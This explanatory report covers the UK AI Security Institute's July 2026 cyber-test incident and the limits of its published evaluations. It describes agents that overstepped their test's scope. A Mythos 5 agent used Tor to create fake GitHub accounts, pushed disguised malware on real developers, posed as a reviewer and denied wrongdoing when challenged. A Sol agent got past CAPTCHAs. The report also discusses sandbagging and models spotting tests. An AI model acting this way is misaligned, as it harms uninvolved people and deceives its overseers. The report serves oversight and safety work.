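Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to press a volunteer to accept malicious software. The volunteer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access but had no system for monitoring their use of it during the test. It paused its riskiest cyber tests for about nine weeks and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, under stricter rules.

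### What the agents did

Staff compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the agents' remit, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI reported none by the other five models, which had 44 runs between them.

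If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to this behaviour and the runs were independent, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance only about one time in 60. The runs were not independent, however. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub login details so that other agents on the same test could use them, and later left written instructions for coordinating. AISI found that subsequent agents picked up accounts and material left this way. CyberScoop reported that the Sol agent was one of those that reused another agent's GitHub credentials. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

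That agent had tried to solve its exercise through a supply-chain attack. It mistook two real developers, who had nothing to do with the test, for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches of keywords and internet addresses. It created several GitHub accounts, using the anonymity network Tor to get round the sign-up checks. From one account it submitted what looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained a hidden program for installing malware. It used another to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. The agent also emailed the developers to push them into approving the change, and sent files through a transfer service for people, or their AI coding assistants, to run.

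When another GitHub user publicly called the code malicious, the agent denied it. It then replaced the harmful part with a new variant of it, while claiming to have corrected a mistake. The maintainer still refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a sealed-off environment, where it could do no damage.

The Sol agent registered accounts with six internet service providers of various kinds, getting past four CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block automated users). It then put a malicious server online to attack the target inside the range. The attack failed because the server was on a non-standard port, and OpenAI found no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

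AISI called the evidence mixed on whether the Mythos 5 agent understood that its targets were real. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it seemed more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet it apparently concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. If it made that mistake, its conduct would look less like a willingness to harm people, but the emails and malicious code still reached the developers.

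Anthropic and OpenAI had announced both models before the runs, so this was not a pre-deployment test in the usual sense. But customers could not buy the tested versions, because the institute had switched off the filters that block hacking requests. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. That is reassuring about ordinary customers, but less so about AI companies and other testers, who also run capable models with their protections off.

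### Three days before anyone noticed

On the morning of 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code change and declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models, then reviewed all 122 runs over the following days.

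The institute responded quickly, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. The alert depended on luck, because the institute's general monitoring detected the agent's use of Tor but was not designed to follow what it did on GitHub. An agent that had created its accounts over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. At least one outsider recognised the code as malicious before the institute stopped the run, and the agent, still active, argued back. The institute acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

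This incident is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, although Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether incidents like it were staged to show off the power of developers' new tools. The institute is not selling a model, its own account of the incident is embarrassing, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

### Why the agents were online

The institute normally gave AI agents open internet access in its cyber tests. A human attacker can download tools and look things up, so testers who deny a model the same help may underestimate it. The institute wanted the agents to be able to download the tools they needed, and did not anticipate that they would use the connection to contact strangers.

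The institute had judged this risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes online critics who thought the models obviously should not have had open access, particularly after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

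The critics have a good case, because the institute also had warnings from its own work. UK AISI published its findings on cheating in cyber tests on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions. Two days later it published lessons from attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally, but it had no comparable monitor on its own ranges. Cheating on a puzzle is much less serious than sending malware to a volunteer, but it was reason enough to ask what an agent with an internet connection might do.

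The tasks contributed to the misbehaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. AISI also had not told the agents what they must not do online. It thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but acknowledged that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

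Other testers had trouble in the same months. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from tests meant to be offline, and that a Meta model exploited an outside service during a misconfigured test by Irregular. In the British case, the institute had opened the connection on purpose, so the incident was easier to prevent than one caused by a broken or misconfigured barrier.

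### The changes of 1 October

After the incident, AISI promised to make three changes before restarting its riskiest cyber tests, and on 1 October it announced that it had made them.

The institute first tightened network controls in its cyber ranges, the only tests that did not already have fine-grained ones. Staff must now also justify giving an agent any internet access. Fine-grained controls could, for example, let an agent download a tool from an approved copy of a software library but not create a GitHub account. Listing the permitted destinations is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because testers are unlikely to think of every service an agent might use, as the Sol agent's six providers show.

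To close the three-day gap, the institute promised live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. People could not read every step of dozens of long runs in real time, so software, probably another model, will presumably check them first. This is difficult because almost every command in a hacking test looks like an attack. The monitor has to identify whom the agent is attacking, which the agent itself got wrong in July.

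The institute also changed how it designs tasks and the environments they run in. Designers should now assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its instructions, and limit in advance what it could reach if it did. The institute promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, which should catch faults like those in July. Clearer instructions should also help. In the later simulations with GPT-6 Astra, an explicit ban on everything out of scope prevented most of the attacks, but not all. Network controls matter more than the wording because they don't depend on the model following instructions.

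Several of the institute's teams took part in the work, with support from the NCSC. They worked on technical security and on how the institute makes decisions about risk during its tests. The work on decisions may prove as important as the monitoring, because decision-making was part of what failed in July. Staff had once had good reasons for open access, and nothing forced them to reconsider it when the models improved.

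### What stopped and what restarted

The pause covered only the highest-risk cyber evaluations, so the institute could continue its other work. On 1 October it said it could resume "most evaluation activity", so some tests were still paused. By December it was again publishing results from full attacks on simulated networks, according to a Help Net Security report on the Zero Energy tests.

Because of the pause, the testers could not have run their riskiest hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, even if Anthropic had shared it with them. The pause presumably also limited their testing of GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. Anthropic had meanwhile suspended outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks because of its own incidents, and announced on 31 August that it had resumed them, according to Reuters.

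The institute may also have less freedom to choose its test conditions in future. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses testers' requests to enable internet access and when a test must stop. This is reasonable, since the model that may attack someone is OpenAI's, but it also gives the company more say over how an independent body tests its products.

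### The cost in realism

An attacker who gets stuck while breaking into a company can search for an error message, download a tool or read about a flaw published last week. A model without a connection has only what it learned in training and what the testers put on its machine. The systems on the offline Zero Energy range, for example, lacked security updates. An attacker with a connection could have read about the flaws those updates fixed, while a model trained before the updates came out would have had to discover the flaws itself. The two OpenAI models took over the network anyway, but a weaker model might fail offline and succeed online.

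Scores from before and after the change are also harder to compare. A new model that does no better on a closed range than its predecessor did with open internet access may still be better at hacking. The institute could measure the difference by testing the same model on one range with and without internet access, restricting the online runs to approved sites.

A closed test also leaves out the deception of real people, which is a large part of real hacking. Testers can use simulated people instead, as the institute did in its later supply-chain tests, but models may notice, as GPT-6 Astra usually did. Because the July agents were using the real GitHub, what they did is unusually good evidence of what such a model will do. No tester could justify collecting such evidence that way again, because the people affected had not agreed to take part.

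One compromise is to give agents network access in stages. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* summarises a proposal by the writer Ava Callegari in which testers would start with simulated networks and copies of online services, then move to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. Agents would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a fixed list of destinations and human approval for certain actions. Staged access would fit the institute's existing tiers of testing, but a short testing window may not leave time for the later stages.

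Evaluators have no agreed rules on internet access in pre-deployment tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards. A common standard would help the institute in particular, because a developer comparing two testers' results needs to know whether both let the model go online.

### Since October

AISI described the October changes as the first phase of its security work. It was also searching older tests for similar behaviour that staff might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time of its August report, according to iTnews.

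On 23 October the institute published its study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, which includes the simulations of eight models described above. Anthropic published its own analysis at about the same time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise when they are being tested. If the newer models are only better at spotting tests, the institute will need its network controls as much with them as it did with Mythos 5.

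In August the institute also said it intended to have METR independently review the incident, and that the two were still working out the review's scope. No review had appeared on the institute's blog by 26 October.

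## What can and cannot be concluded from the published results?

The published results are good evidence of what some models could do under the institute's test conditions, but weaker evidence of what a model cannot do. They don't show how likely the released product is to cause harm. Outsiders also see only part of the institute's work and can check only some of that.

### How results reach the public

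The institute's own reports give the most detail. The two joint reports from 2024 state the number of tasks, the settings and the margins of error. Later publications usually cover one subject, such as hacking or sabotage, so a reader has to combine several sources to get a full picture of a model. For GPT-6 Astra, these are the September 2026 paper on supply-chain attacks, the December post on hacking and OpenAI's system card.

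The developer writes the system card and decides which of the institute's findings to include. OpenAI left the institute's results out of its card for o1 but included some in its card for GPT-6 Astra. If a card includes no findings from the institute, its testers may therefore still have found something.

AISI's December 2025 *Trends Report* combines two years of tests without naming the models, so readers can't trace its figures to any company or release.

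When Ilott and Leung gave their total of 16 models on 13 November 2024, the institute had not yet published results for any named model. It first did so six days later. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, put the total at over 30 by late October 2025, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. By then the institute had published full results for two models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and comparison scores for three others.

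The gap has since narrowed. By December 2026 the institute had published results for about 25 named models, though many appear only as comparisons or in a single kind of test. The government has not published a newer total than "more than 30", so outsiders cannot work out what share of the tested models this is.

Google is the most obvious absence. No title or summary in UK AISI's blog index up to 26 October 2026 names a Google model, although Google DeepMind seems to have been the first company to give the institute early access. The institute may have agreed not to publish, or may have had nothing it thought worth a post. Readers can't conclude from this that Gemini models did better or worse than their rivals.

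Press counts can also be misleading. In January 2026 Raconteur reported that the institute had published only two detailed evaluations but had evaluated 22 anonymised models, with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. The figures of 22 models and 1.8 million attempts match those of a contest that Gray Swan AI ran in 2025, in which members of the public made the attempts.

### Why the institute holds results back

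According to techUK (2024), the trade association for British technology companies, the institute said in early 2024 that it would not disclose detailed results or methods, to prevent manipulation. Later that year, Ilott and Leung added that results often contain sensitive material.

Even a model's name can be sensitive. The New York Times agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot that had given the institute's testers instructions for making anthrax, according to its article in The Indian Express. Naming it would have shown attackers which chatbot to try. That reason should no longer apply once the developer has fixed the flaw, but the institute has no published rule for releasing such results later.

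Unpublished results can also be useful. In its factsheet on the *Trends Report*, the UK government said that findings feed into daily contact with AI companies, national security agencies and other governments. Those groups can act on details that the public never sees.

Outsiders can check only some of the institute's results. The government wants the *Trends Report* to "build trust, promote openness", but outsiders can't reproduce an average over unnamed models on private tasks. In November 2024 the institute released dozens of tests that run on its Inspect software, and anyone can use these on a public model. Its results on open-weight models are also fairly easy to repeat, at least where the tasks are public. Outsiders can't repeat the most important tests, which use private tasks and versions of closed models without safeguards.

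An independent reviewer could examine those tests confidentially and report whether they support the institute's conclusions. The institute already accepted independent review when it asked METR to review the July 2026 incident, and it could request the same for a sample of its test results.

### Could the scores be too low?

A success is usually more informative than a failure. If a model breaks into a simulated network without cheating, it has the ability to do so under those conditions. If it fails, the testers may have used the wrong prompts, given it too little computing power or stopped too soon, or the model may have held back on purpose.

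Tests with few attempts can also miss rare successes. If a model can complete an attack in one attempt out of 20, it has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of failing all ten attempts in a test, in which case the testers would probably record that it can't do the task. An attacker who made 100 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers also have months to improve their methods after a release, while the institute has had less than a week with some models.

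The institute acknowledges that its tests may understate what models can do. It published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, and in 2026 it measured how much its own computing limits had lowered scores. It can now roughly estimate the shortfall in hacking tests, but it has much less evidence of this kind for chemistry and biology.

Testers can also overrate a model, since the institute found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. A score therefore shows the least a model can do only if someone has checked how the model reached it. A well-checked success settles that the model can do the task, while a failure could change with further testing. Readers need to check the test date and computing limit before relying on either result.

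### Could they exaggerate the danger?

Critics can make the opposite complaint about the cyber results. The institute got them from models without safeguards, on networks that nobody was defending.

A result obtained without safeguards may overstate what attackers can do today, but it is a reasonable guide to what they may soon be able to do. Safeguards can fail, and open-weight models tend to reach similar abilities within months.

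A model's success rate on the institute's range can't be used to forecast how often real attacks would succeed. For illustration, if an attacker had a one-in-two chance of getting round the safeguards and a one-in-three chance of getting into a company's network, and the model then had a one-in-four chance of evading the security team, the attack would succeed about 4% of the time, even with a model that never failed on the range. But an attacker who tried a thousand such companies would succeed against about 40 of them. The institute's tests measure only one of the numbers needed for this calculation.

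Evidence from real attacks is starting to appear. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that a major attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

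These statements support the institute's general warning but do not confirm its scores. Burnham inferred the use of AI from the speed and nature of the attack before the investigation had finished, and he did not name a model. Reports may also have increased partly because victims have become better at recognising AI. The simulations leave out responses such as the department's decision to take services offline as a precaution. Burnham said there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data.

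### Was the tested version the one on sale?

Tests of an early checkpoint can understate or overstate the risks of the released product. Further training usually makes a model more capable, so an early version may understate what the product can do. For example, the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the first. But developers also add filters shortly before launch, so a safeguard test on an early version may make the product look easier to break than it is.

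The institute's supporters can point out that a dangerous skill rarely disappears between two close versions of a model, so capability findings carry over fairly well to the released version. Because safeguard findings do not carry over well, the institute should repeat those tests on the final version whenever there is time.

A test before release also can't cover what the developer changes afterwards. Testing is currently voluntary, so the developer decides whether to send the institute an updated version, and customers have no way of knowing if it did. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants significant changes in a system's abilities, safeguards or use to trigger a new assessment, according to the Society for Computers and Law.

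### Without a common method

Testing bodies in different countries use different tests. Raconteur reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had repeatedly objected that the British institute and its US counterpart had no common standard. It added that some people think such tests therefore can't be used to judge whether a model is safe.

The second point is partly wrong, because the institute never declares a model safe, but the lack of a standard does make results hard to compare. In the 2024 hacking tests, the same version of o1 looked like an advance in the American results and slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the British ones. A developer with two such reports could quote the more favourable one.

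Governments have been working on common practice for evaluating models. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, promised that in July Britain would publish best practice on evaluations, ARY News reported. In May the British and Australian institutes agreed to develop common practice and exchange findings, and perhaps staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The international network of testing bodies met in Seoul in July, and UK AISI's post about the meeting covers agreed practice and "open questions". The institute is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street.

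A full standard may have to wait until the science is more settled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the speed of technical change. It also finds that new AI safety practices often fit badly with established risk management methods, or even undermine them. If governments fixed a set of tests now, the tests would probably become too easy for models within a year or two, as most of the institute's hacking tasks did.

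Testing bodies could agree on a standard for reporting more easily than on which tasks matter. Each body could state which version of a model it tested and when, whether the public could use that version, how many attempts the model was allowed and how much computing power the tests used. This would resolve many of the apparent contradictions between reports.

### The tester's dependence on the tested

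The institute needs the companies' goodwill to get their next models, so it has a motive to be gentle with them. Its access also depends on other governments. In July 2026, MPs warned in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain risked having its access to AI cut off "at whim" by its allies. Two months later, the White House asked developers to hold models back.

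The institute has nevertheless published embarrassing findings. On 28 September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had attempted supply-chain attacks in simulations. OpenAI still supplied GPT-6.2 Astra for testing before that model's release in mid-November, so the institute kept its access after a bad result in that case. There is no equally clear example for Anthropic.

At a hearing of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in October, OpenAI and Anthropic representatives also described what they would do if the institute or an intelligence agency warned them about a model. TVN24's Polish report *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* quotes Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI as saying the company could halt the model's training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model from the market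 if the evidence was convincing.

These promises are useful because the companies made them to Parliament, but each company would still decide for itself whether the evidence was convincing. Both men also pointed out that a developer doesn't always control a model that another firm hosts, so even a willing company might be unable to switch it off.

The institute's dependence on the companies probably distorts which results it publishes more than the results themselves. Changing a score would be a serious deception involving many staff, and there is no evidence that this has happened. Delaying a post, leaving out a name or choosing a less awkward subject would be easy, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice. The lack of published problems with a model therefore doesn't show that the institute found none.

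### What Parliament has been able to find out

MPs have complained about the lack of information almost from the start. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, worried by reports that the institute could not get access to some models, asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish its reasons. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, repeated the request in its *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. The government that took office that summer has moved away from such disclosure, and by January 2026 ministers were declining to give a running commentary on which models the institute tested.

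By 2026 MPs were having trouble reaching the institute itself. On 8 July the Business and Trade Committee took evidence from three ministers, including Narayan, in what its chair, Liam Byrne, called the final panel of its inquiry. The transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), lists nobody from the institute.

The committee asked that month to meet the institute. The reply was slow and the date offered fell in the recess, so Byrne complained to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, on 7 September. He called the meeting "central" to the committee's evidence and told de Zoete, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He wanted a reply by 15 September and sent Narayan a copy of the complaint.

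No public reply about the meeting has appeared, and it is unclear whether it took place. De Zoete wrote to Byrne that month, but the parts of the letter ITPro quoted were about access to Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The institute was dealing with its July security incident for much of the period, which may explain the delay. Still, a body that publishes only some of its results should make time for the MPs who are trying to judge its work, because they are among the few outsiders who could ask about the unpublished results.

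The committee heard from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in October and published its report in November. It praised the institute's expertise but listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims. It also insisted that Parliament, companies and the public are entitled to know who sets the limits on AI and on what evidence.

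### Does a test before release come too late?

Testing just before release makes most sense if the danger begins when customers get the model. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 began before then. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and some of the Claude models that reached outside organisations did so in tests, so checking the finished models could not have prevented either incident.

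In a post on 12 October 2026, the institute said that serious risks now arise during development. The post was about the practices that frontier developers most urgently need, rather than the qualities of any finished model. In late November it wrote to Burnham that companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that this was accelerating. It believed, with much uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

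If a company uses one model to write the code or prepare the training data for the next, a fault in the first could pass to the second before an outside tester had seen either. The institute tests for this with simulations of sabotage in an AI company, but these can't show what a model has actually done inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

OpenAI has reorganised its own checks for similar reasons. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model is first confined to research, then used by employees and finally released, and that it must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out of their containment so that staff can find the gaps. It also monitors all internal use in which a model has tools. These measures are sensible, but the company's own staff run them.

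British law lags behind this change. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* objects that existing laws apply mainly once an AI system is in use, and that regulators can't test or block a system before then. The business committee wants safeguards to apply during development too. In the United States, federal agencies have issued ten practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that they are voluntary.

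The test before release is worth keeping as well, because most people who might misuse a model can't reach it until then, and a filter repaired the week before launch still protects against them. Narayan confirmed in October that the institute was testing new models "to identify risks early", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. For misuse by the public, testing before release is early enough if the developer then acts on the results.

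OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can stop a release late in development. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Duff Gordon told MPs the model "didn't refuse enough" and that its alignment had not progressed far enough. OpenAI had already trained the model and run it internally, so the decision did not address the risks from those stages.

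Testing throughout development would create its own problems. An unfinished model changes from week to week, so a result could be out of date before anyone had written it up. The institute would need staff working with several companies almost constantly, and each company would have to show an outsider its most secret work. The institute has made a start by attacking prototype safeguards and the monitors that companies use internally, but testing models during training would require much wider access, which none of the published memoranda provides.
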